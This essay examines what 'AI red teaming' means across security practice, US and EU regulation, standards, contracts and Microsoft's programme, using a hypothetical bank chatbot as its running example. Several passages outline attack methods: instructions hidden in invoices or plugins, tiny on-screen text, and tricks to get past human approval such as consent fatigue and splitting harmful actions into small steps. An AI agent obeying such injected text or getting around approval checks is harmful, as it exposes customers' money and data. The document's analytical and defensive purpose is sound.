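Some people who value interpretive evaluation would still prefer to call it evaluation. Cattell writes that when policymakers ask AI companies to red-team their models, the term "more means 'evaluate'". *Comparison requires valid measurement* adds that automated methods have blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, in which testers score a model on a prepared set of tasks. It also quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. In that usage, testers explore a model through red teaming to find a problem, then measure the problem through evaluation.

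The claim that a red team has always needed an adversary is false, and the main reply to it comes from military history. Long before AI red teaming began, some military red teams challenged their own side's assumptions without playing the enemy, and the UK Ministry of Defence still defines red teaming mainly as critical thinking.

But this history justifies the name for only some of the work that companies now call red teaming. A devil's advocate tries to show that the organisation is wrong. A debt adviser does similar work if she suspects that the bank has misunderstood frightened customers and looks for conversations that prove it. A contractor who runs 5,000 stored prompts through the chatbot and reports the percentage of bad answers isn't challenging anybody's assumptions, so "evaluation" is a better name for that work, even if the prompts are attacks.

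Current usage favours the broad meaning, at least in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as evaluators who search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Of these, only misuse clearly implies someone with bad intentions. Wide use can make a meaning legitimate but still leave it unclear. This matters because, as Gillespie and colleagues note, companies advertise red-teaming when they launch products, and the word reassures the public, governments and investors. If the bank only rated its assistant's tone, its claim to have red-teamed the product is defensible but misleads customers who assume it simulated attacks. A customer worried about bad debt advice could also be misled if the bank tested only for resistance to attack.

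### The word, the money and the expertise

The arguments look less opposed when matched with the disputes they can help to settle:

| Argument | What the word means | What deserves money | Who is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers take the easiest route | No bearing | Supports testing the whole system | Supports teams that know both AI and software |
| Security already has methods and tools | Little bearing | Supports adapting them before paying for new ones | Supports including people who know how to use them |
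| Red teaming requires an adversary | Supports the narrow meaning | No bearing | No bearing |
| Older red teams challenged assumptions | Supports a broader meaning | No bearing | No bearing |
| Deciding what is harmful is a value judgement | No bearing | Supports paying for work on standards | Supports including people who know the harm |
| Many harms need no attacker | No bearing | Supports testing ordinary use | Supports including people who know the users |

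On funding, security specialists have a reasonable complaint about neglect. tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* reproduces an abstract in which Richard Harang of NVIDIA says that most research on the security of language models focuses either on social harms and content moderation or on the model alone. His team helped secure dozens of applications there and found that most of the "non-transferable" risk, presumably risk that a company can't pass on to someone else, lay in the security of the whole application.

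The abstract gives no figures, and a team that companies call in to secure applications will mostly see security risks. The larger problem is that the bank can't compare stolen money with bad advice without deciding how much each matters. Gillespie and colleagues' point about value judgements therefore applies to the budget as well as to the chatbot's answers.

Some jailbreak work may deserve less money than it gets. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also argues that testers rarely compare a model's help with what people could get from ordinary tools such as web search. The hackers' criticism of "penetrate and patch" suggests spending less on all testing and more on design. At the bank, that might mean paying engineers to limit what the assistant can do with customers' money before paying anyone to attack the assistant.

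Calling the work red teaming doesn't guarantee proper pay either. Most participants in the 2024 DEF CON event received nothing. DEF CON Franklin says the event paid $7,850 to 48 people, an average of about $164 each, and McGregor and colleagues give a slightly lower total. Gillespie and colleagues say AI companies sometimes reward outside experts with credits for using their models, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

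The two sides come closest on expertise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* makes the strongest claim for the security tradition, but it also advises consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harms, and so concedes that security skills aren't always enough. The red team still makes the decision after consulting an expert, though. Gillespie and colleagues want the public to have more say in the values behind the tests, and worry that leaving people out lets the designers decide those values.

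They also doubt that technical knowledge is enough. Employees who red-team their company's products usually understand the models, but they may have little training in the relevant languages, history, law or ethics, and the company may not reward them for learning these subjects. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online services.

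The 2024 DEF CON event suggests that the skills of finding faults and judging them can belong to different people. The participant who earned the most had never heard of model evaluations before the event and learned what the judges needed while taking part. The judges already worked in AI, security or law, but they still had to consult legal specialists and look up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues think the judges coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. They recommend that an organisation that can't judge reports about one of its model's uses should consider prohibiting that use. For example, if the bank has nobody who can tell good debt advice from bad, it should consider stopping the chatbot from giving debt advice.

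A qualified person may still be unable to do the work for long. Gillespie and colleagues warn that playing a harasser or a trafficker can cause "moral injury", distress from acting against one's own moral code. They found little research on AI red-teaming's effects on mental health, so they rely mainly on evidence from content moderators and similar workers. The bank could reduce the risk by separating the role of attacker from that of evaluator. Someone who has been through serious debt may be an excellent judge of how the chatbot talks to a frightened customer, but she may not be willing to play a loan shark.

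## What laws, standards and contracts ask for

Some official wording on red teaming covers only simulated attack. Much of the newer wording on AI covers both simulated attack and interpretive evaluation, so a company can often choose which one to do to comply with a law or contract that requires red teaming.

### Three American definitions

NIST's glossary uses the Committee on National Security Systems' definition of a *red team*, which describes people authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities against an enterprise's security posture". They aim to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders in an operational environment. This definition covers a tester who plays a fraudster against the bank's defences, but not a debt adviser who asks the chatbot about missed payments, because she isn't imitating an attacker.

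The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "AI red-teaming" broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that dedicated teams most often do this work with adversarial methods. Its examples of flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition extends beyond security and doesn't necessarily require an attack. "Most often" describes usual practice, not a requirement. The debt adviser would therefore have been red teaming under the order if she had searched systematically for misleading answers, and so would the tester playing a fraudster.

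The definition mattered because the government paired it with a reporting duty. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report the results of safety and security testing. Companies then gave the Department of Commerce their red-team results. But the definition listed flaws only as examples, so one developer could have tested mainly for bias and another mainly for whether its system would help with cyberattacks, and both could have called their results red-team findings.

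President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the first sentence of its definition remains in NIST's glossary, under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The entry omits the sentence about adversarial methods and harmful outputs, which makes it even broader. Under this entry, an engineer who methodically checked whether the bank's chatbot crashed on old telephones could arguably claim to be red teaming. Because the same glossary also contains the security definition, a contract that required red teaming "as NIST defines it" could lead to a dispute over which entry applied.

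*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats red teaming as only one part of a wider programme of testing and defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. An outside debt adviser could qualify, but the bank's own hackers would not, however realistic their attack. Read literally, the definition would also exclude the Microsoft red team's work on Microsoft's own products.

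In February 2024, while the order was in force, the policy institute IAPS (2024) urged NIST to define and distinguish different types of AI red teaming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports on a workshop held the same month, where researchers were still asking whether red teaming had to be adversarial. In *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, the UK communications regulator Ofcom also finds no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming or what it should lead to.

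### What EU law requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is much more specific. It requires some financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", a name that causes confusion, according to Deloitte's *Is Threat-Led Penetration Testing the new penetration testing?* The definition Deloitte quotes describes an "intelligence-led (red team) test" that imitates real attackers' methods against a firm's critical live systems.

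The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, distinguishes penetration tests from red-team exercises in much the same way as older security guidance. By that distinction, DORA's "penetration testing" is a red-team exercise.

The duty falls on firms whose failure could do wide damage, including systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous calendar years. The authorities can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify the test. According to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*, a compliance vendor's guide, these firms must be tested at least every three years, and the detailed rules have applied since 8 July 2025.

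A public authority follows each test from start to finish. An outside intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks working out who might attack the firm and how. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed objectives called "flags". For a bank, a flag might be the ability to approve a large transfer.

The firm's defenders don't know about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they did. A small control team does know, and if the testers get stuck, it can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, with the authority's agreement. An attack on live systems can interrupt services or corrupt data, so the rules set requirements for the testers. An external team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each.

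Afterwards the red team and the defenders each write a report and replay the attack together, and the firm prepares a plan for fixing the weaknesses. If the firm has met the requirements, the authority can formally confirm this in an attestation. The attestation seems to depend on whether the firm ran the test properly, so a bank could receive one even if the attackers captured every flag. This makes sense for a learning exercise, since a bank that had to stop the attackers in order to pass might look for weak ones. But customers would be wrong to read the attestation as proof that the bank is secure.

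Interpretive evaluation can't satisfy these rules. Three hundred conversations with worried borrowers would produce no threat intelligence or flags, and wouldn't surprise any defenders. Even AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't qualify as this kind of covert test, because OpenAI's staff knew about them.

A bank could also complete the test without anyone attacking its AI assistant. The bank chooses which critical or important functions to include, and the testers look for a route to the flags. If they can reach the payment system with a stolen staff password, they may have no reason to try the assistant.

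### What the EU requires of AI developers

The AI Act places a different duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" in that duty. Providers must do this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, as part of a wider evaluation that reflects the state of the art. A bank that only builds a chatbot on another company's model would not normally have this duty.

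The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate the model particularly before it first goes on the market. They can use internal or independent external testers, as appropriate. A developer's own staff could therefore do work that meets the EU's description of adversarial testing but falls outside CISA's definition of red teaming.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that gives providers more detail. According to the European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. Providers who don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show this in another way.

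The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" among possible evaluation methods, along with others such as benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Because the list only gives examples, a signatory could choose methods that it didn't call red teaming, but it would still need some adversarial testing to meet Article 55.

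According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires testers' methods for drawing out a model's abilities to match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A tester might therefore need a criminal's tools and patience for one evaluation and an ordinary user's setup for another.

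HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* stresses the security side of the code. The company recommended red teaming and bug bounties while the code was being drafted, and it sells related services. The code requires safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks, and protection against particular kinds of attacker, including insiders. It also suggests interviews and community consultations to study a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. These methods are closer to interpretive evaluation, although the code lists them separately from red teaming.

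A jailbreak test would clearly count as adversarial testing under Article 55 if it concerned a systemic risk. Sincere conversations about debt would be harder to describe as adversarial. They could form part of the wider evaluation if the developer had reason to think bad advice from its model posed a systemic risk, but one bank's poor answers about mortgages probably wouldn't pose one.

The evidence goes into a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Signatories must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what kind of question the testers asked and whether the scoring looks sensible, but they are far too few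 to check a failure rate. If 2 per cent of a model's replies were harmful, a random sample of five would contain no harmful replies about 90 per cent of the time.

| | DORA's threat-led test | AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Selected financial firms | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What the testers work on | Live systems behind critical or important functions | The model |
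| Whose behaviour shapes the test | Attackers identified through threat intelligence | Potential misusers and expected users |
| Main evidence | Threat-intelligence report, reports by attackers and defenders, and a remediation plan | Results, methods, scoring and random samples |
| What the evidence supports | An attestation that the firm met the testing requirements | The developer's case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

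The last row shows one respect in which the code is stricter than DORA. Under DORA, if testers capture a bank's flags, the bank can keep trading while it makes repairs. A developer that signs the code agrees not to release a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer sets the criteria and makes this judgement itself.

The code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the subjects on which it should refuse requests. An interpretive evaluator could use this specification as a written standard but, as with the GPT-4o update, the standard helps only if someone tests the model against it.

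After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This would address the complaint that providers' usage policies discourage good-faith research, at least for the evaluators a provider selects.

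Neither EU duty ensures that anyone checks what the bank's chatbot tells a customer in arrears. The model's developer may never test the bank's version, and the testers who simulate attacks on the bank don't have to assess the quality of the chatbot's advice.

### Standards for testing AI

International standards may eventually give companies a shared definition of AI red teaming. The standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a joint project on the subject, numbered 42119-7, in April 2025. The planned document will cover definitions, objectives, "attack vectors", methods and reporting for all types of AI system. The mention of attack vectors suggests an adversary, but the published scope doesn't limit the harms that testers should look for. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN's page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed the project as an approved work item, so companies can't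 yet rely on a finished text.

A related ISO/IEC draft, 42119-8, covers systems that produce text in response to prompts. It describes red teaming as a way to assess quality, including safety. *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, an article in Smart Cities World, describes the draft's red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks. Checking the chatbot's debt advice could count as red teaming under the draft's description but not under the article's.

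ETSI EN 304 223 is a separate European standard for AI security. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* reports that developers must test a system's security before release and that operators should test it again before deployment. The tests cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. A security-style exercise, rather than an evaluation of the chatbot's kindness, would suit this standard well. Like the ISO/IEC documents, such a standard generally binds a company only if a law or contract requires it to comply.

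### The supplier shall red-team the system

CSET warned after the 2023 DEF CON event that a testing requirement would be "wide open for interpretation" if regulators treated red teaming as a synonym for testing and didn't define it. It recommended a shared definition that covers both safety and security. The executive order's definition covered both, but a company could still satisfy it by testing for only one, because the definition established what counts as red teaming without requiring every kind.

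Private contracts can have the same problem. Suppose the bank buys its assistant from a supplier and the contract contains this clause:

> The supplier shall red-team the system before release.

Supplier A hires two security testers for three weeks to hide instructions in invoices, try to reach other customers' accounts and attack the app's connections to the bank. Supplier B recruits 40 people to talk to the assistant about debt and has raters judge the conversations. Both suppliers can reasonably claim to have complied. But the bank would learn little from A's tests about the assistant's advice, and little from B's about how easily a thief could misuse the assistant.

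The clause has other gaps. Either supplier could test an early version or the model alone and argue that this was "the system". Neither has to show the bank its results. A supplier could also find that strangers can read customers' balances, release the assistant without fixing the problem, and still have done the red teaming that the clause required.

At the Carnegie Mellon workshop, Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university, proposed a list of things to specify for any exercise. Before testing, these include the exact version and its safeguards, the threat model, the criteria for success and the make-up of the team. During testing, they include the instructions, time and access that participants receive. Afterwards, organisers need to decide who can read and verify the report and whether anyone will work on repairs. A better clause for the bank could turn these questions into obligations:

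> Before release, the supplier shall test the complete assistant it intends to release, including its payment functions, on dummy accounts. (1) For at least 15 working days, testers who did not build the assistant shall act as a fraudster who knows a customer's name and telephone number, has no password, and can send the customer documents. They shall try to obtain another customer's data or move money without the account holder's request. (2) At least 20 testers, half of whom have missed a loan or mortgage payment, shall hold 300 sincere conversations with the assistant about debt. Two raters shall judge each conversation against the attached standard for false reassurance, wrong information and failure to mention free debt advice. (3) For at least three further days, testers shall look for harms that this clause does not name. (4) The supplier shall give the bank a description of the version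 it tested, the testers' instructions, the number of attempts, every successful attack, every rating, and 30 conversations the bank selects at random. (5) The supplier shall repair the faults, and testers shall then look for new ways to cause the same harms. The supplier shall not release the assistant until the bank has accepted any remaining fault in writing.

The figures are illustrative, and a smaller bank might not be able to afford them. But suppliers would have to quote for the same work, so the bank could compare their prices. The new wording also avoids the verb "red-team", so a supplier couldn't choose the cheaper meaning. Supplier A would have to add the conversations, and Supplier B the attack.

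A precise clause also has a drawback, because testers who follow it exactly might never consider the estranged husband with access to a joint account. The three days of open-ended work give them some time to look for such cases. The bank could ask them to explain which unlisted harms they considered and why, to keep them from settling for easy failures.

The last item lets the bank accept a remaining fault because some weaknesses have no complete fix. If the contract prohibited release until every prompt injection failed, the supplier might never be able to comply honestly and would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Written acceptance requires someone at the bank to decide whether a transfer limit or a confirmation screen makes the remaining risk tolerable.

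The bank would still depend partly on the supplier's honesty. Under DORA a public authority has a role in approving the testers and validating important documents, but an ordinary contract involves no such authority. The bank could reserve the right to approve the testers and speak to them without the supplier present. It would also need a term covering changes after release, because a supplier that replaced the model six months later could otherwise rely on tests of an assistant that customers no longer use.

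## Programmes that combine the two, and proposals to separate them

The bank's improved contract clause requires both an attack and sincere conversations, but it doesn't specify whether the same people should do both. Microsoft gives both kinds of work to one team. Some researchers want red teams to examine a project from its conception to its retirement, or to work alongside studies of ordinary use. The bank could also keep the two activities apart, with separate names, staff and reports.

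### Microsoft's combined team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team still worked mainly on application security in 2021. Since then, it has devoted more of its operations to what Microsoft calls responsible-AI harms, such as hate speech, content about self-harm, and stereotypes, while continuing its security work. In a summary of the paper, Microsoft (2025) describes the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both.

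By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media breaks the products down as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots (AI assistants), so about three-quarters were more than a bare model. The news site DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024. If Microsoft counted operations the same way for both figures, most of the operations behind the paper took place that year.

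The team describes each test in five parts. The *system* is the model or product under test, and the *actor* is the person whom the testers imitate. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of an attack, the methods for each stage and the exact steps. The *weakness* is the fault that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. The actor can be a scammer, but can also be a typical user who runs into a failure by accident. Two cases from the paper show how the scheme covers both:

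| Part | Video application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | An attacker | A distressed user |
| Main steps | Scan the application's services, upload a malicious file, and watch for replies that reveal internal resources | Hold conversations that express depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm |
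| Weakness | Outdated software that let outsiders misuse the server | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | An attacker gains privileges without permission | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

The video application relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program. An attacker could use a specially written file to make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf, which might expose internal resources. A team that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this fault. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

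The testers played a range of chatbot users, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental-health advice and someone who intended self-harm. Microsoft was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, which were to describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and grade the possible harms by severity. But the paper doesn't report how the chatbot replied or how often it failed. The case is therefore good evidence that a security team included users with no hostile aim in its tests, but not that the team was good at finding bad replies.

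Another case without an attacker has the same limitation. Testers gave an image generator prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty runs per prompt are enough to reveal a strong tendency, but Microsoft published four example pictures and no totals.

The scheme also suits break-ins better than conversations. For the distressed user, the team's listed tactics included "defense evasion", a security term for getting past protective measures, although a grieving person who asks a chatbot for comfort isn't evading anything. Microsoft can record an interpretive finding in this form, but the testers have to describe an ordinary conversation in an attacker's terms.

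The paper recognises that harmful content is harder to assess than a security flaw. Microsoft still wants testers to play innocent users, because it thinks harmful content is probably worse when such a user triggers it than when someone obtains it with a jailbreak. The paper criticises safety research for mostly assuming hostile intent.

Microsoft's red team combines attackers and evaluators, but it leaves much of the measurement to partner teams, which run the standard safety benchmarks. The red team looks for new kinds of harm and problems specific to a product.

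### What the team has published since

In April 2025, the team published a list of ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides the failures into security and safety, a distinction the team finds useful even though it handles both. Security failures affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures often harm users or society, for example when an agent gives some users worse service than others without being told to. At the bank, an assistant that revealed another customer's balance would have a security failure, and one that gave vaguer debt advice to customers with poor English would have a safety failure.

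The next version, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), leans towards security. Following a year of testing, it adds seven categories, all mainly about attackers. The new categories include plugins that carry malicious instructions in plain English, on-screen text too small for people to notice, and misleading material that an attacker introduces early in a session to influence later steps. The Microsoft team warns that testing the model alone won't reveal some of these problems.

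The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. Sometimes they relied on "consent fatigue", in which people receive so many requests that they stop checking them. They also split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but gives no counts. This matters to the bank, which might rely on the customer's final tap to stop a bad transfer. An attacker could exploit a customer's habit of tapping "yes", and the same habit could lead an honest but hurried customer to approve a costly mistake. Both kinds of tester therefore have reason to study the approval screen.

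An update can be expected to focus on gaps in the earlier list, so the new categories aren't evidence that the team has lost interest in ordinary users. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces policies for sensitive interactions between people and AI, and an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. But the team's 2026 posts on agents don't include the results missing from the distressed-user case.

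RAMPART, a tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, may make it easier to test for both kinds of failure. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes it as a framework in which engineers write hostile and harmless scenarios as tests and rerun them whenever they change an agent. The tests can check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. The bank could use one to learn whether its assistant would respond to an innocent request to pay the rent by emptying a savings account with a withdrawal penalty. Neither definition of red teaming reliably covers this harm. But someone has to think of the scenario first, and RAMPART's most developed tests concern prompt injection.

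RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, safe behaviour in at least 80 per cent of runs. With that threshold and 20 independent runs, an assistant that obeyed a hidden instruction one time in ten would pass about 96 per cent of the time. A bank whose assistant moves money would need a much stricter threshold and many more runs.

### Red teaming the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming starts too late. They propose red teaming at a *macro* level, which covers a system's whole life, and a *micro* level, which covers the model inside it. The macro level has seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

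At inception, the bank's red team would ask whether customers in debt need a chatbot at all, who wants one and why, and what it must never do. During design, the team would examine how the chatbot handles errors and whether it tells customers when it is unsure. After launch, the team would check whether anyone would notice if the advice gradually got worse. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored conversations and whether customers know where else to go for help.

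Micro-level testing looks for the limits of a model's abilities, unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and risks that could later appear in real use. Majumdar and colleagues draw its methods from the 12 strategies and 35 techniques that Inie and colleagues collected from people who prompt models by hand. They also want testers from different communities to say what counts as harm to them. Findings at each level should inform work at the other. If the bank learns that many users will be recently bereaved, it should test how the model talks about death. If the model handles the subject badly, the bank should reconsider where to deploy it.

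Attackers and evaluators can each work at either level, so the two levels don't correspond to the two definitions of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues' proposal allows for both definitions but adds a third, in which red teaming is a critical-thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution is suitable and robust. Before anyone builds the assistant, a red team has no system to attack and no replies to judge, so it can only challenge the plan, as a military devil's advocate would. Majumdar and colleagues therefore object to treating red teaming as strictly adversarial and describe it as a collaborative search for what the organisation has overlooked.

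Microsoft's experience supports starting early. When it introduced Clarity, a tool that questions engineers about a project before they write any code, Microsoft said that the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always begin with design mistakes that nobody questioned. By the time a red team finds one, engineers may have to redesign a nearly finished product. Microsoft gives no figures and was promoting its own tool, but the claim is plausible, since deciding not to let the bank's assistant pay strangers takes much less work before engineers have built the payment function.

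The macro level's breadth is a problem. It includes backup procedures, data destruction and staff who ignore alarms because too many are false, which risk managers and engineers already handle under other names. If all this counts as red teaming, the bank could hold a two-hour workshop on its plans and advertise its chatbot as red-teamed. Majumdar and colleagues wouldn't accept that, because they want testing at both levels throughout a system's life, but a customer couldn't tell from the advertisement that the bank had only held a workshop.

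They present the framework as a proposal and don't report a trial of it. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, and that the tools for it still need developing. They also add a "meta" level for risks that emerge when agents, people and organisations interact. This could help with the agent-initiated harms that both definitions tend to miss, but it gives the bank even more to coordinate.

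### Watching ordinary use

*Reality Check* instead proposes red teaming mainly for adversarial use and field testing for regular use. In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people use a system in a controlled setting, over several sessions spread across days or weeks. Evaluators record the conversations, ask participants about the experience and what they did next, and mark whether particular problems appeared. They should randomly assign participants to different versions of the system and, where possible, keep them from knowing which version they have. Because the participants are research subjects, evaluators also need procedures to protect them.

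In field testing, unlike interpretive evaluation, participants don't have to imagine what another user might do. Field testing can also measure what *Reality Check* calls second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using a system. For example, an evaluator can judge that "Don't worry about the missed payment" is bad advice, but a field test could show whether people who receive such advice pay late.

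Detecting that effect could take a large test. Suppose 4 per cent of borrowers who use the current assistant miss their next repayment, and better wording would halve that share. The bank would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It couldn't keep giving some borrowers advice it already knew to be dangerous, so it would have to correct obvious faults before the test.

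The two methods could work in sequence. A red team might find that the assistant drops a correct warning about arrears when someone argues with it, and a field test could then show how often ordinary customers argue. *Reality Check* also calls for red-team results to inform decisions about whether to deploy. But the two methods partly overlap, because its public red-teamers include people with no adversarial expertise who look for everyday failures, much as interpretive evaluators do.

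*Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no field test. It acknowledges that this kind of research is generally slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that no infrastructure exists for studying these effects. Three of its authors were at Humane Intelligence, which runs public red-teaming exercises, so they knew the practical problems well but also had an interest in seeing such work grow.

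### One arrangement or two

Full separation would be the opposite of Microsoft's arrangement. A bank, for example, could have a security team that simulates attacks and an evaluation team that judges conversations, each with its own name, budget and report. NVIDIA already uses different names for security and content-based red teaming, though it doesn't require different teams. Sinha and colleagues propose merging AI and cyber red teams, but this would mostly unite people who study attacks, so it leaves open whether interpretive evaluators should join them.

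| | One team | Two teams | Evidence or argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skills | Attackers and evaluators can share what they learn | Each team can specialise | Evidence that the work needs many skills; argument about which arrangement uses them better |
| Reporting channel | One record shows related faults together | Each team can set its own standard of proof | Evidence that the findings need different proof; argument about how many channels to have |
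| Who may stop a release | One team makes a single recommendation | Each team could have a veto | Mostly argument, with a few cases |
| What outsiders can conclude from "red-teamed" | Little, unless the report gives details | Which activity took place, if the names differ | Evidence that exercises vary widely; argument that clearer names would help |

Microsoft's account suggests that even a large combined team lacks some of the skills it needs. In several operations, the team relied on subject experts to judge content that neither its testers nor a language model could assess. Microsoft also considers cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence essential. Few people have all these abilities and can also attack a payment system.

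*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) uses the term "interactional labor" for repeatedly playing a malicious person, anticipating harm and recording the results, and examines how this work affects testers' mental health. Dividing the roles would reduce the strain, but a combined team could divide them internally, so the strain is a better argument for separate jobs than for separate departments.

The main advantage of a combined team is that its members can connect each other's findings. An evaluator might notice that the bank's assistant repeats odd phrases from payment descriptions, and a security tester on the same team would recognise a route for prompt injection. Separate teams could share the same information, but only if they talk regularly. The sources don't compare how often the two arrangements catch such faults.

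Microsoft thinks its scheme makes a wide range of findings easier to interpret and share. But some findings need more evidence than others. Judges at the second Generative Red Team wanted proof that a failure was systematic, whereas the bank would need to act immediately on one reproducible leak of its account records. The bank could record all its findings in a single register but use different rules for each kind. It could send the leak straight to security engineers and keep it confidential until they fixed it, while sending a pattern of cold replies to the debt advisers who wrote the standard.

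Red teaming helps only if someone can delay the product. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that red teaming and other exercises inform decisions about whether deployment is appropriate. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that a central process checks before release that product teams have dealt with the risks. Neither statement gives the red team a veto or the final decision.

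OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its own experts were uneasy about it, which suggests that testers' authority matters more than their place in the organisation. A separate evaluation team with a veto might have stopped the update, although one case can't show that vetoes generally improve decisions.

Two vetoes could also conflict. The bank's security team might want the assistant to ask for confirmation before every action, while the evaluators might find that exhausted customers stop reading the requests. Microsoft's findings on consent fatigue suggest that the security team should worry about this too. If the two groups still disagreed, a senior manager would have to decide and should write down the reason.

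People outside a company have the least information about what its red teaming involved. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company's pre-deployment reviews and red teaming covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service. A customer can't tell from this whether the testers spent more time simulating attacks or examining how the models respond to distressed users. If the two kinds of testing had separate names, the customer could tell, but still wouldn't know how thorough the testers were or what they found.

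In an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, red-teaming results varied with the instructions, which shows why the name alone isn't enough to describe an exercise. They took instructions from five real exercises and used a language model to rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version, running 22,500 attacks against five models. Instructions with examples tended to produce more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm tended to produce fewer. The most general and the most specific descriptions of harm both produced more successful attacks than those in between.

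The attackers were AI systems using instructions originally written for people, so the effects on human testers may differ. But the result matters for combined teams, because evaluators need clear definitions of harm to judge replies consistently, and giving attackers the same definitions might make them less successful. A joint team should probably write separate instructions for the two jobs.

Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming results "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. This claim is too strong for some security findings, because a tester who extracts a planted balance has found a leak whatever the instructions were. It is much more persuasive for failure rates and for reports that testers found nothing. If the bank announces that testers found no harmful debt advice, customers need to know whether anyone asked the testers to look for it.

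The case for separate names and results is therefore stronger than the case for separate teams. The bank could let its attackers and evaluators share an office, dummy accounts and a map of the system, then publish a separate statement on each test. For the attack, it would report how long security testers attacked the finished assistant, what access they had and whether they reached another customer's money. For the evaluation, it would report how many conversations people held about debt, what standard the raters used and how many replies failed it.
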